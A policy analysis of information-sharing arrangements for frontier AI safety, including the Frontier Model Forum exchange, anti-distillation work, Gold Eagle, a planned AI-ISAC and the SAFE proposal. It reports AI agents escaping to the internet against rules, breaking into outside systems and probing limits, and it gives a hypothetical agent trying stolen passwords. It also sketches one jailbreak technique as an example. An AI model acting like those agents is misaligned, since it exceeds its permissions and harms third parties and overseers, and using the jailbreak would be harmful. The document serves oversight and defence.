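| Threat detection and security | Improve detection systems, compile indicators and build profiles of attackers |
| Safe development of models | Change safety-related training practices, for instance by generating artificial training data to close a known gap |
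| Incident response | Prepare procedures and countermeasures for particular threats |
| Model evaluations | Design safety and security tests, including staged attacks |
| Safeguards | Strengthen defences against known methods of attack |
| Safety research | Advance research on responsible development and independent testing |
| Safety guidance | Write internal policies and compliance procedures on safety and security |
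| Monitoring | Improve systems that detect odd behaviour, unauthorised access or misuse |
| Vulnerability assessments | Find and repair weaknesses in its own systems |

Any other use is outside the agreement. This limit matters more for AI developers than for banks in an ISAC, because a detailed account of how a model fails may reveal how its developer built it, while a report of a fake login page reveals little about the bank that sends it.

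The Forum says its legal and technical systems keep exchanges secure and confidential, protect intellectual property and comply with competition law. It has not said publicly whether a member can report anonymously, who at each company may read a report, or what happens to a member that misuses one.

### How one flaw would travel

Suppose testers at company A, a member, discover that its model refuses a dangerous biology question but answers it when the user scatters the question through a long programming task. This flaw is a jailbreak, so it belongs in the first category. Company A may send the other five members a description of the method and supporting material, such as sample prompts and a note of which filter failed. If it finds that customers have already used the method, it can report what it knows about them as a threat. If the answers are more expert than earlier tests suggested,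 it can report a capability of concern. Prices, release dates and sales plans fall under none of the categories, so company A should leave them out.

Company B receives the report and tries the method on its own models, which counts as model evaluation. The method works, so B's engineers generate hundreds of variations and train the model to refuse them, while its monitoring staff search for customers who have tried anything similar. All of this is permitted, but B may not tell A's customers that A's model is unsafe, or use the sample material to make its own model better at programming.

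Some uses are harder to classify. The samples might show where A draws the line between a student's question and a dangerous one. B could then refuse fewer harmless questions, making its safeguards more precise and its product more attractive. The Forum's summary limits improvements to "safety and security purposes only", and B could argue that this one qualifies.

Under the published description, company A does not have to send the report, and B does not have to fix the flaw, tell A whether the method worked, or warn the smaller businesses that have built products on B's model. An ISAC's members have the same freedom, but a bank that ignores a warning mostly endangers itself and its customers, while an AI developer that ignores one can endanger people who have never used its product.

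### What the Forum says it has achieved

After almost a year, in February 2026, the Frontier Model Forum reported in *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* that its members had shared material ranging from security flaws and collections of jailbreaks to improved safety protocols, and that this had supported their efforts to make their models safer. The Forum had also used the agreement to develop guidance on model outputs and datasets for testing, both of which deal with requests about biology or computer security that could serve a legitimate or a harmful purpose.

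In May the Forum went further and said that sharing had led to "concrete safety and security improvements across member firms". It did not describe any of them. The claim is plausible, since six companies with similar products and attackers would probably learn something from each other in a year. But it could be true whether they shared five warnings or five hundred, and even if one company sent nearly all of them.

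The Forum plans to try sharing information with non-member companies, beginning with other frontier developers. An obvious candidate is Elon Musk's xAI, which TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world* described in July as the only major frontier developer outside the Forum. Full members must show that they can develop or deploy frontier models at scale, have a record of safety work, and intend to contribute. The Forum also wants to explore sharing with governments, and to distribute tools too sensitive to publish. Each addition would reduce the intimacy that supporters consider essential.

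### The campaign against distillation

The press has reported only one specific use of the exchange, and it concerns the copying of members' models. In April 2026, Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported that the three companies were using the Forum to detect "adversarial distillation". Distillation means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one, and the companies call it adversarial when it breaks the stronger model's terms of use. The report relied on unnamed people familiar with the matter. A fuller version in the Hindustan Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China*, said that OpenAI confirmed it was taking part, while Google, Anthropic and the Forum declined to comment.

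This problem suits an ISAC well because all three companies face the same copiers and each can act on a warning at once. Copying a model takes an enormous number of requests, which leave a recognisable pattern in the developer's records. A developer that spots the pattern can close the accounts and tell the others how it recognised them, before the same customer turns to a competitor's model. The participants hope to detect more attempts, identify who is responsible and stop them.

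The companies present the exchange as a safety measure. The Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* argues that a copier can reproduce a model's main abilities without its protections. Meserole told Congress that foreign states could use such copies against the United States, and that once someone publishes a copy, any criminal can use it without safeguards. He also said that no effort to secure US critical infrastructure would be effective without a parallel effort against distillation.

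The companies also have a lot of money at stake. US officials have estimated that unauthorised distillation costs American developers billions of dollars in profit a year, according to a person who described the findings to Bloomberg. City AM's *US AI firms team up to avoid another Deepseek moment* presented the exchange mainly as a defence of the companies' commercial edge against cheaper Chinese models. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against concentrated corporate power, told Tom's Hardware that many of the companies' views about safety were "very genuinely held", but that the firms were also commercially vulnerable. A commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai linked the distillation accusations to the case for US controls on AI chip exports to China.

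The exchange probably serves both safety and commercial purposes, but the commercial purpose seems to determine what counts as an offence. Developers sometimes let outsiders distil their models to build products that do not compete with them, whereas a rule written purely for safety would cover any copy that lacked the original's safeguards, whoever made it. The commercial motive may also explain why rivals agreed to cooperate, since each of them gains by reporting a copier and has nothing embarrassing to admit. A company whose own agent has broken into a stranger's computer has little to gain by reporting it and an embarrassing failure to admit, so success against distillation would be little evidence of whether members report their own failures.

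It is unclear whether the campaign has succeeded. In February, Anthropic named three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, as copiers. At the end of September, OpenAI accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation (Ruberry, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*, 2026). In November, a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents found that the methods were becoming more sophisticated (AsiaOne, *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip curbs bite*, 2026). The exchange may still have made copying slower or more expensive, and better detection would also produce more accusations. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that uncertainty about competition law was limiting what the companies shared. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, argues in *AI Distillation Attacks* that the industry's defences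 are necessary but insufficient without government help.

### The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic also want to create a body that would set rules, which the Forum's exchange does not do. Their model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private non-profit that writes and enforces rules for US brokerage firms, licenses the people who work in the industry and watches the markets for manipulation. Constellation Research's *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?* (2026) explains that members fund FINRA through fees and that a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, oversees it.

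Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed an AI version in July 2026. Developers would fund it and the US government would back it, but independent experts would hold most of its board seats. At first, companies would voluntarily submit frontier models for testing up to 30 days before release. Once the tests proved reliable, a model would have to pass them to be sold in the United States. The chief executives of Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI welcomed the idea, TechCentral reported. Anthropic's Dario Amodei preferred a federal agency with legal power to block unsafe models. Hassabis gave up running Google's AI work in August and is now Google DeepMind's chair, with more time for policy, according to The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026).

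The plan no longer includes a government overseer. OpenAI said on 15 September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026). Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the companies intended to proceed without government oversight. They had wanted federal involvement, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support within the Trump administration (Stan, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, 2026).

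The Chinese news site Wallstreetcn gave a longer account of the same report in 李's *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*. It says that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia had publicly opposed a new regulator, and that the White House then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves first. The authority would support outside testing before release, accredit auditors, set rules for reporting safety and security incidents, and spell out how developers should carry out their earlier voluntary commitments. The working group had not decided whether the authority should test models itself. CAISI already does some of this testing, though some members of the group doubted it had the resources to keep up.

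The group had not settled who would join, either. It did not expect to include Meta or many developers of open models in the first round of assessments, though the standards could apply to them later if their models became capable enough. Some people in the industry worried that the authority would become a barrier to competitors, especially those that publish their models. One person who had worked with the Forum doubted that another organisation would solve the problem, since companies and politicians sometimes create new bodies to answer public concern.

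As of early December 2026, the authority is best described as a plan. The detailed reports date from late September, when its name was tentative, its enforcement powers were undefined and the organisers had not yet contacted some of the candidates to lead it. The companies hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027.

At the end of September, six companies, including Meta, Nvidia and the three behind the authority, signed a voluntary accord with President Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). They agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December to monitor model safety and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. The authority's intended members may already answer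 to the White House for some of the same work.

If the authority launches with real powers, it will complicate the Forum's exchange. The case for the exchange assumes that people speak more freely when nobody present can punish them, and a private regulator could inhibit them as much as a public one. Three companies would belong to both bodies, and they would need firm rules to stop the authority from using a confidential warning shared in the exchange as evidence of a breach.

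### Objections and replies

Outsiders cannot examine the agreement because the Forum has published only a description of it. Its defenders can reply that secrecy makes members willing to talk, and that the description already covers the categories and permitted uses. But the Forum could publish the rules while keeping the warnings, including any jailbreaks, secret. FS-ISAC and IT-ISAC publish terms that deal with anonymity and confidentiality, and thousands of firms still share information under them.

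The Frontier Model Forum also publishes no figures on how much its members share. Its *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) describes the agreement on one page, with no count of reports or of members that sent any. FS-ISAC likewise advertises its successes without saying how many of its warnings failed. The Forum could show whether the exchange was active, without identifying any company, by publishing the number of reports in each category, the typical delay between discovery and warning, and the share of reports that led a recipient to change something. Meserole's preference for "signal rather than volume" suggests the objection that a target for the number of reports would encourage trivial ones, but publishing these figures would not create a target.

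Critics also point out that the Forum depends on the companies that would report their failures to it. Its six members fund it through fees, and its operating board consists of one executive from each. Four of these executives have titles in policy or public affairs, and none has a title in security engineering. The Forum's operating revenue was $3 million in its 2025 financial year. If all of that came from fees, members paid an average of $500,000, twenty times IT-ISAC's top rate, and losing a member that paid the average would cut revenue by a sixth.

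Banks pay for FS-ISAC and elect the people who govern it, so the Forum can fairly reply that this is how such bodies normally work. That is a good defence of an exchange of warnings, whose members have every reason to want accurate information, but a poor one of a body that sets standards. ARI, a US advocacy group, argues in *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* that companies which might benefit from weak oversight should not write the rules that bind them. It adds that developers have retreated from safety commitments over the past year. This objection counts heavily against the Standards Authority in its present form, which no longer has a federal overseer like FINRA's. It counts for less against the Forum's exchange, where the main danger is that members will leave out whatever embarrasses them.

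The incidents of 2026 suggest that they may have done so. OpenAI's public statement prompted Anthropic's search for similar cases, and Irregular's checks uncovered Google's. Neither account credits the Forum's exchange with a warning, although all three developers belonged to it. Supporters can answer that a confidential exchange leaves few public traces, and that members may have traded useful details after the news broke. They can also say that the agreement was written for attacks on models, and that OpenAI's managers did not at first understand what their agents had done. The last point is a fair excuse for OpenAI's silence in early July, but it does not explain why OpenAI didn't tell Anthropic in confidence on 20 July, when it connected its agents to the break-in. Anthropic had to learn of it from the public announcement the next day.

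## The case for a centre convened by government

A government agency could bring the developers together instead of leaving them to organise themselves. It would receive their reports, add the government's own information, and pass warnings to the companies and public bodies that need them.

Much of what a state knows about attackers is classified. An intelligence agency may learn that a foreign group plans to copy a developer's model weeks before the developer sees anything odd in its records. The agency can't publish this, but it can brief a few employees with security clearances, or declassify the one detail the company needs. Such intelligence also helps defenders decide what to fix first. Cybersecurity Dive's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026) points out that officials know which industries criminal gangs are targeting and what hostile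 states want to spy on or sabotage.

A government can also reach people who would never join an exchange for AI developers. Suppose a company finds that its next model can take control of the pumps at a water plant. It can hold the model back, but it probably has no list of the utilities that run the same pumps, and a utility might ignore an unexpected email from an AI company. Services Australia took almost 36 hours to notice one from OpenAI. Federal agencies already deal with operators in every critical sector. In GovCIO Media & Research's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring 'Machine Speed' to Cyber Defense*, Bob Costello, a former chief information officer of CISA, said that better sharing would especially help small operators and local governments, which may lack the resources to find threats themselves.

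Supporters also point out that an agency such as CISA doesn't sell AI models, so it doesn't compete with the companies that would share information with it. In the Forum's exchange, a company that describes how its safeguards failed has to trust five competitors not to use the details to improve their products.

### The AI-ISAC, from a Senate roadmap to a draft memo

The idea of a government-backed ISAC for AI is older than the Trump administration's plan. In May 2024, four senators from both parties published a roadmap for AI policy that asked congressional committees to explore whether AI needed its own ISAC to link companies with the federal government. CISA's AI collaboration playbook of January 2025 invited developers to send information to the agency, but did not set up an organisation they could join.

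According to Cybersecurity Dive, the administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 told the Department of Homeland Security, CAISI and the Office of the National Cyber Director to set up an AI-ISAC to share intelligence about AI security across the critical infrastructure sectors. It would be the first ISAC for a technology rather than an industry. Banks, hospitals and power companies could all have reason to take part, so its membership might be very different from the Forum's.

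Progress has been slow. On 3 February 2026, Nick Andersen, then CISA's executive assistant director for cybersecurity, said that agencies were reviewing a draft memo with several options and that he knew of no timeline. Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* reports that he considered the most important task to be finding the right balance between government and industry leadership. Officials didn't want to duplicate private arrangements, or to design the centre so badly that companies felt they needed a parallel group. The members of the Frontier Model Forum had signed their own agreement eleven months before Andersen spoke.

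Public reporting since then has not recorded a launch, a budget or a list of members. CISA did at least rebuild a forum for such conversations in July, when it created ANCHOR-CI, a framework of councils through which infrastructure companies share information with officials and advise them, as Edwards (2026) reported in *CISA Forms ANCHOR-CI Framework to Strengthen Critical Infrastructure Security*. ANCHOR-CI draws on lessons from an older advisory framework that, according to Andersen, had never explicitly covered cybersecurity.

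### Executive Order 14409 and Gold Eagle

The government moved much faster on a narrower problem. AI models had become very good at finding flaws in software, and the volunteers who maintain open-source programs were receiving more bug reports than they could handle. On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). It gave the Treasury 30 days to form a clearinghouse with any AI companies and infrastructure operators that chose to take part. The clearinghouse would keep participants from duplicating each other's scans, confirm that reported flaws were real, and help get patches written and distributed.

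It opened on 14 July as Gold Eagle. The Treasury hosts it, with support from CISA and the Department of War, according to The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*. The Treasury is an unusual host for a software project, but large banks were among the first companies to use Mythos, the Anthropic model whose hacking ability had alarmed officials. AI companies, security firms, utilities and banks can use the platform to coordinate their work, according to *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse* (Gold, 2026). The White House declined to name the participants, though Anthropic has said it will participate.

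When Gold Eagle launched, the administration had not said which agency would run it day to day or how it would protect sensitive data. SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) noted that the initiative coordinates repairs but does not order anyone to make them. By September, *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley Rein, described the Treasury, CISA and the Department of War as jointly managing it.

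Suppose AI tools find a flaw in a free software library that many water utilities use. A bank, a start-up and a student all report it in the same week.

Anyone can submit a report through VINCE, an online platform that the government operates with Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, according to Cybersecurity Dive. Gold Eagle adds software to handle the much larger volume of reports that AI tools produce. CISA tells people with a conventional report to keep using VINCE.

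The software checks whether each report describes a real flaw and looks for duplicates, so the three reports about the library should become one. Automated tools then rank the reports for the CERT Coordination Center, the institute's team of specialists in software flaws. CISA's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Process* describes its analysts as already doing the same two checks by comparing each new report with those on file.

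According to ExecutiveGov's *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting*, a report that meets CISA's requirements becomes a case in VINCE. Analysts and the maintainers of the affected library then work out how the flaw works and how much damage it could do. A White House official said that a joint team of government and industry engineers would help rank and fix flaws.

*Repair and disclosure.* The maintainers write a patch. Where necessary, CISA can work with them to give the utilities time to install it before the flaw becomes public. CISA, the maintainers and whoever reported the flaw then aim to disclose it together. If the maintainers do not answer, or will not agree to a reasonable timetable, CISA's rules allow it to disclose the flaw 45 days after it first tried to contact them, whether or not a patch exists.

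The phrase "AI cybersecurity clearinghouse" is misleading, because Gold Eagle handles software flaws found by AI, not failures of AI models. If Gold Eagle had opened eight days sooner, OpenAI could have sent it the software flaw that it reported to a supplier on 6 July, but not a report that OpenAI's agents habitually looked for ways around their limits. Wiley Rein's lawyers advise that active incidents still belong in the existing reporting channels, so the victim of a break-in by an agent would also have to report it elsewhere.

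Another part of the order told agencies to develop classified tests of how well AI models can hack. It also told them to design a voluntary framework under which a developer could let the government examine its most capable models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners received them. The order states that none of this authorises a compulsory licence. National Law Review's *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* treats this process as separate from Gold Eagle. The process would inform officials about one dangerous capability at one company at a time. Agencies may share their assessments with developers "as appropriate", but Google would have no assured way to learn the results of tests on an OpenAI model.

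### Designs for a centre that covers AI failures

The most detailed design for a government centre, from 2024, is an early-warning system. It borrows from the way security researchers disclose software flaws, but covers dual-use capabilities, which are model abilities that could do serious harm as well as good. Whoever discovers one reports it to a coordinator inside the US government, and the coordinator passes the important reports to agencies and companies that can prepare. For example, if a developer found before release that its model could break into industrial control systems, agencies could use the model to find and fix the flaws in those systems before anyone else had it.

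Anthropic has since done something similar without a government coordinator. Through Project Glasswing, it gave selected organisations its Mythos model so that they could secure their software first. The Internet Governance Project's *Defending Cyberspace* (2026) cites this as evidence that developers can organise early warning themselves. But Anthropic decided who was warned, and a less responsibly managed company could decide to warn nobody.

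The planned AI-ISAC would be a membership body concerned mainly with attackers. Another proposal, also from 2024, would have developers report to a national AI safety institute that has technical staff and no power to punish. CAISI, which began as the US AI Safety Institute, is the closest existing body.

| | Early-warning system | AI-ISAC | Safety institute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | Anyone who finds a dangerous capability, and those who can defend against it | AI companies and probably infrastructure operators | Developers that agree to share |
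| Location | A coordinator inside the government, assigned by Congress | Led by the Department of Homeland Security, with industry's role undecided | A technical agency such as CAISI |
| Scope | Help with weapons or cyberattacks, and evasion of human control | Attacks on AI systems and attacks that use AI | Test results and safety findings |
| Powers | Voluntary reporting, compulsory reporting or both | None announced | None to compel or punish |

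OpenAI's incident of late May, in which agents reached the internet against the rules, would have tested all of these arrangements. It would have been reportable to an early-warning system if the escape counted as evasion of human control, and a legal duty to report might have made OpenAI's managers decide sooner whether it did. An AI-ISAC built to share news of attackers has no obvious role in an incident without an outside attacker. A safety institute could have heard about it informally and asked Anthropic and Google to search their own records, but only if someone at OpenAI had chosen to contact it.

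The institute looks like the best recipient for reports of near misses, because for these it matters more that developers are candid than that the recipient has the power to act. It would still need wider membership than the US government has achieved so far. Earlier federal agreements gave officials access to major new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before and after release, but left out some frontier developers, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

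### Telling an agency that can punish

An agency may not compete with developers, but its government can shut down their products. In June 2026 the Trump administration forced Anthropic to take its Claude Fable 5 and Mythos models offline because of security worries, then relaxed the order weeks later. A developer would remember this when deciding whether to tell officials about a worrying test result.

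The administration has since brought policy and enforcement closer together. In October, President Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate the government's work on AI. One of its vice chairs is the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection and competition law. According to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*, the group's charter proposes examining whether AI companies should have to notify the government of security breaches, hacking incidents and attempts to bypass safeguards. If a company volunteers such information now, the government could use it to justify a reporting requirement the company does not want.

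Companies have raised the same fear about Gold Eagle, even though reporting an unpatched flaw in someone else's software is much less embarrassing than reporting that their own model misbehaved. In *The catch in Trump's new bank cybersecurity hub*, Pape (2026) cites a cybersecurity lawyer's warning that a bank's reports could expose it to regulators or lawsuits. Shane Barney, a former security chief at a federal agency, told GovCIO Media & Research that companies might be especially reluctant when a flaw has no fix yet. Developers that submit models for testing also face what the Congressional Research Service calls "more probing questions" about their design and training data.

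Supporters can answer that the fear is about what officials do with a report, and that a government can restrict what they do. A government centre could match FS-ISAC's limits on regulators if an agency with no enforcement role ran it and was barred from forwarding reports to agencies that have one. Barney wants Congress to go further and protect companies that report themselves. The 2015 Act already provides some protection, and a White House official said Gold Eagle would be "fundamentally challenged" without it.

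This is a good answer in principle, but it is less persuasive from an administration that has already reversed itself on which models a company may sell, because a promise of restraint lasts only as long as officials want to keep it. A statute would be more convincing than an executive order, which the next president can revoke, as President Trump did with his predecessor's main order on AI on his first day back in office.

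### Staff and money

CISA would be the natural host for a government centre, since it already receives reports and knows the infrastructure operators. But it has lost more than a thousand employees, including important experts on AI security, according to Cybersecurity Dive. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, says the agency has lost a third of its staff and the White House has proposed cutting another $700 million from its budget. *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (Axios, 2026) quotes one person in industry as saying that companies now find it harder to know whom to share intelligence with. Information sharing depends partly on knowing the person at the other end, so replacing those employees would not immediately restore what the agency lost.

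Andersen, who became CISA's acting director, insisted that the agency was ready to play a leading role in carrying out the June order. But CISA has been absent from public discussions of the Super Intelligence Force. Experts cited in *As the White House touts its AI task force, CISA is conspicuously missing* (Geller, 2026) said the group could struggle to work with infrastructure operators without CISA.

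Gold Eagle does not seem to have a secure budget either. The order relies on money Congress had already approved, and the Treasury's 2027 budget request did not specifically include funds for the clearinghouse. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and has long worked on vulnerability disclosure, told Cybersecurity Dive that the CERT Coordination Center could not afford enough analysts for a programme of this size. She was also unhappy that the Treasury was leading it, because researchers and software makers have trusted the Coordination Center for decades and have working relationships with CISA, but have neither with the Treasury.

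State and local governments lost federal support when Washington stopped funding the MS-ISAC in September 2025. A year later the centre's operator, the Center for Internet Security, began a pilot programme with OpenAI, according to StateScoop's *Center for Internet Security launches AI cyber defense pilot* (2026). Participants will use OpenAI's technology to find weaknesses and decide which to fix first. The help is probably welcome, since many local governments have fewer than five security employees, according to SC Media's *Center for Internet Security partners with OpenAI for AI cybersecurity pilot* (2026). It also means an AI company is supplying some of the defence as federal support declines.

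The MS-ISAC's experience is only a partial warning for AI. Its members include small towns, whereas frontier developers could easily replace a lost federal grant. But they could not replace the intelligence or the official contacts, which are the main reasons to involve a government. A centre funded by the developers' fees would also depend on the companies it was meant to be independent of, as the Forum already does.

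### Too many reports in one place

A government centre with a broad remit could easily receive more reports than its analysts can read. If the law penalised companies for failing to report and defined reportable events vaguely, they would have good reason to submit all the tens of thousands of questionable cases they were investigating this autumn. Moussouris advised Gold Eagle, "Don't boil the ocean", because one organisation can handle far fewer flaws than critical software contains.

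AI can do some of the reading. Dan Lorenc, chief executive of the software security firm Chainguard, said that organisations had become much better at using models to separate real flaws from nonsense, and that worries about validation were "probably a bit outdated". His company runs its own coordination programme, so he has an interest here. But his claim is plausible for software, where a tool can often run the program to test whether the flaw is real. A report that a model misbehaved is harder to check, because an analyst may need access to the model and may have to rerun it many times.

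A central collection of reports would also attract thieves. Moussouris called a central store of unpatched flaws a "juicy target", since a single break-in could yield more than attacks on a thousand separate software projects. Gold Eagle's administrators said in July that they were building a way to distribute information about flaws without leaks. CyberScoop's *FinCEN investigates cybersecurity incident, takes systems offline* reported that in November an intruder got into some systems at the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network, a Treasury bureau that collects confidential reports from banks. Nobody has reported a connection to Gold Eagle, which is also housed in the Treasury. A store of working jailbreaks and dangerous test results would be at least as attractive, and some of its contents would stay useful for longer, because developers can't always repair a model as quickly as a program.

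A centre could limit the damage by holding only a short description of each report and the name of a contact, leaving the working attack with the company that found it. Analysts would have more trouble confirming reports, and a recipient would have to ask the finder for the details before it could test its own models. That delay is probably worth accepting for the most dangerous capabilities, but withholding the details of an ordinary jailbreak that thousands of users may already know would mostly slow down the repair.

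## The case for existing centres and open exchanges

A hospital or freight company that uses AI agents cannot join the Frontier Model Forum's exchange, and the government's AI-ISAC has not opened yet. Two proposals would give such organisations somewhere to report. IT-ISAC wants the centres that already serve each industry to handle AI threats as part of their ordinary work. A newer coalition of technology companies, the Open Secure AI Alliance, wants an exchange that covers everyone who builds, hosts or uses AI.

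### IT-ISAC's argument against a new centre

In its reply to the Trump administration's plan of July 2025, IT-ISAC argued that AI is one of many tools that attackers use. Nobody has set up an ISAC for phishing or custom malware, and IT-ISAC sees no better reason to have one for AI. A bank targeted by fake payroll emails needs to know the address of the fake page they link to, whether or not a language model wrote them. IT-ISAC thinks members are best served by analysts who watch every kind of threat and can tell them which to deal with first.

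It also pointed out that agencies with intelligence about AI-driven attacks can share it today. ISACs already have procedures for exchanging sensitive material with the government, and staff at a hospital centre know how an attack on a hospital differs from one on a power station. ISAC members have already signed confidentiality agreements, whereas the Forum needed about a year to write one. A new centre would have to vet its members, hire analysts and earn trust, and security teams would have another set of alerts to read.

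IT-ISAC has an interest in this question, since a new centre could compete with it for members, but duplication is already a problem. A private group has called itself the AI-ISAC since it announced its launch in October 2025 (AI-ISAC, *Artificial Intelligence Information Sharing & Analysis Center Launches, Kennedy Space Center*, 2025). If the Department of Homeland Security opens its own centre, two bodies could have the same name. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US agency that writes technical standards, plans a "community of interest" where organisations can exchange lessons from AI incidents.

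Some companies that already belonged to a centre have still formed a new one. In May 2026, AT&T, Verizon, Comcast and five other US communications companies founded the C2 ISAC, although their industry already had a centre. The founders' security chiefs make up its first board. ExecutiveBiz's *AT&T, Seven Others Establish C2 ISAC Cyber Group* (2026) reported that the companies were responding to attacks that AI had made more sophisticated. AT&T also belongs to IT-ISAC's top membership tier, so it knew what a large, established centre could offer and apparently wanted a smaller group as well.

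### What IT-ISAC offers on AI

IT-ISAC has a special interest group on AI that it says meets every other Wednesday. An older IT-ISAC brochure lists monthly meetings, so interest has presumably grown. Members discuss threats, policies, good practice and ways of using AI. The group is for companies that defend themselves against AI-driven attacks or are adding AI to their own systems. A company could tell the group that a model it trained was misbehaving, but it would be talking mostly to customers.

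Few if any frontier developers seem to take part. At least ten of the thirteen Gold members that IT-ISAC displays are not frontier developers, including IBM, Intel, BAE Systems and the food companies Cargill and Bunge. A frontier developer could still be a Silver or Bronze member, since IT-ISAC does not list those tiers alongside its Gold members. Microsoft is the most likely candidate because it helped found IT-ISAC and now belongs to the Forum.

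The $25,000 Gold fee would not deter any of these companies, and IT-ISAC could give them some privacy. Its semiconductor group admits only members that design or make chips, write chip-design software, or build chipmaking machines. A group for companies that train AI models could work the same way, under the agreement IT-ISAC's members have already signed. The six Forum members already have a private group, so for them the main attraction of joining would be easier contact with the companies that use their models.

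### From MITRE's scheme to SAFE

In October 2024 MITRE, which maintains the ATT&CK catalogue, opened a broader exchange, an AI incident-sharing scheme with more than 15 partner organisations. Anyone could submit an incident through a website, and MITRE would remove identifying details before passing the report to a trusted group of recipients.

The scheme does not seem to have become the industry's usual channel. *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (Linux Foundation, August 2026) stated that no "broadly adopted community framework" existed for sharing AI failures in confidence. The foundation, a non-profit that supports open-source software, was promoting an alternative, so it had a reason to play down earlier efforts.

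Public disclosures of incidents involving AI agents have been too slow and too vague. The security company Manifold Security counted 59 publicly reported incidents between July 2025 and September 2026 in which an agent took harmful actions that its operator did not intend. The median delay between the first action and disclosure was 70 days, according to IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* (2026). Only 12% of the disclosures gave the exact model and version, and fewer than a quarter fully explained the cause. Manifold sells security for AI systems and benefits from concern about them, but these omissions would make it harder for others to check whether their own agents had the same fault.

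The alternative is the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), which the Open Secure AI Alliance proposed on 4 August 2026. Nvidia had launched the alliance eight days earlier, shortly after the Hugging Face breach, to develop open tools for securing AI. Nvidia, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face and Red Hat led the drafting of SAFE. They published it as a request for comments, so the details could still change.

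Under the draft, organisations would confidentially report AI security incidents and near misses. SAFE would promptly notify anyone affected, look for failures that recur across companies, and publish advice that others could test. The Linux Foundation compares SAFE to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, a voluntary, confidential scheme through which the aviation industry learns about its mistakes. SAFE would not assign blame or enforce rules, and members would keep their existing legal duties.

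The proposed membership is wide. Campus Technology's *Open Secure AI Alliance Moves to Linux Foundation* (2026) lists AI developers, companies that deploy their models, business customers, independent researchers, operators of critical infrastructure, governments, standards bodies, and firms that supply testing, hosting or tools. Hugging Face, which was outside the Forum's exchange, would qualify, as would a testing company such as Irregular.

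The draft gives near misses equal standing with incidents. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs told Infosecurity Magazine (*NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*) that near misses would be the most valuable reports. He argued that successful break-ins often become news, but nobody publishes cases where an agent tests a boundary and fails to get through, even though other companies running similar agents need to know about them.

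The drafters also want to prevent any single vendor or part of the industry from controlling SAFE's findings. The same process would apply to open-weight and proprietary models. The alliance moved towards independence on 2 September, when Nvidia handed it to the Linux Foundation.

SAFE has made little visible progress. In September the alliance's website still described it as a request for comments (Open Secure AI Alliance, *AI security has to be built in the open*). The Linux Foundation's November newsletter (2026) did not list SAFE among the month's biggest announcements, which included a new project on identity for AI agents. This is weak evidence, since a working group can do a lot before it has anything to announce. Meanwhile, the alliance has kept growing, and the software company GitLab joined in October (GitLab, *Building AI security in the open*, 2026).

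### One near miss, two routes

Suppose a freight company has an AI agent that matches invoices to deliveries. The agent finds the address of a supplier's warehouse system, which it has no permission to use, and tries three old passwords it found in the company's files. All three fail, a monitor raises an alert, and staff stop the agent.

The freight company should call the supplier itself, whichever exchange it belongs to, because the supplier may need to check its records that night. It should also tell the developer of the model. The two exchanges would then help different people:

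| | Through IT-ISAC | Through SAFE, as drafted |
|---|---|---|
| Whom the company tells | IT-ISAC's analysts, if it is a member | The people who review SAFE's confidential reports |
| What they remove | The company's name and other identifying details, if it reports anonymously | Whatever confidentiality requires, presumably including names and passwords |
| Who learns | Other IT-ISAC members | The supplier first, and later anyone who can use the published advice |
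| What they can change | Their own agents' permissions, passwords and monitoring | The same things, with tests and settings they can copy |

IT-ISAC's usual method would not work well here. When a criminal attacks a bank, the bank can share the criminal's address without revealing its own. The attempts on the warehouse came from the freight company's own server, so an anonymous report would have to leave out that server's address, the one indicator that another company's software could look for. A description of what the agent did could still help members, because any of them could check that day whether their agents can read files containing old passwords. But they would not know whether the fault lay in the model, the software around it, or the permissions the freight company had set.

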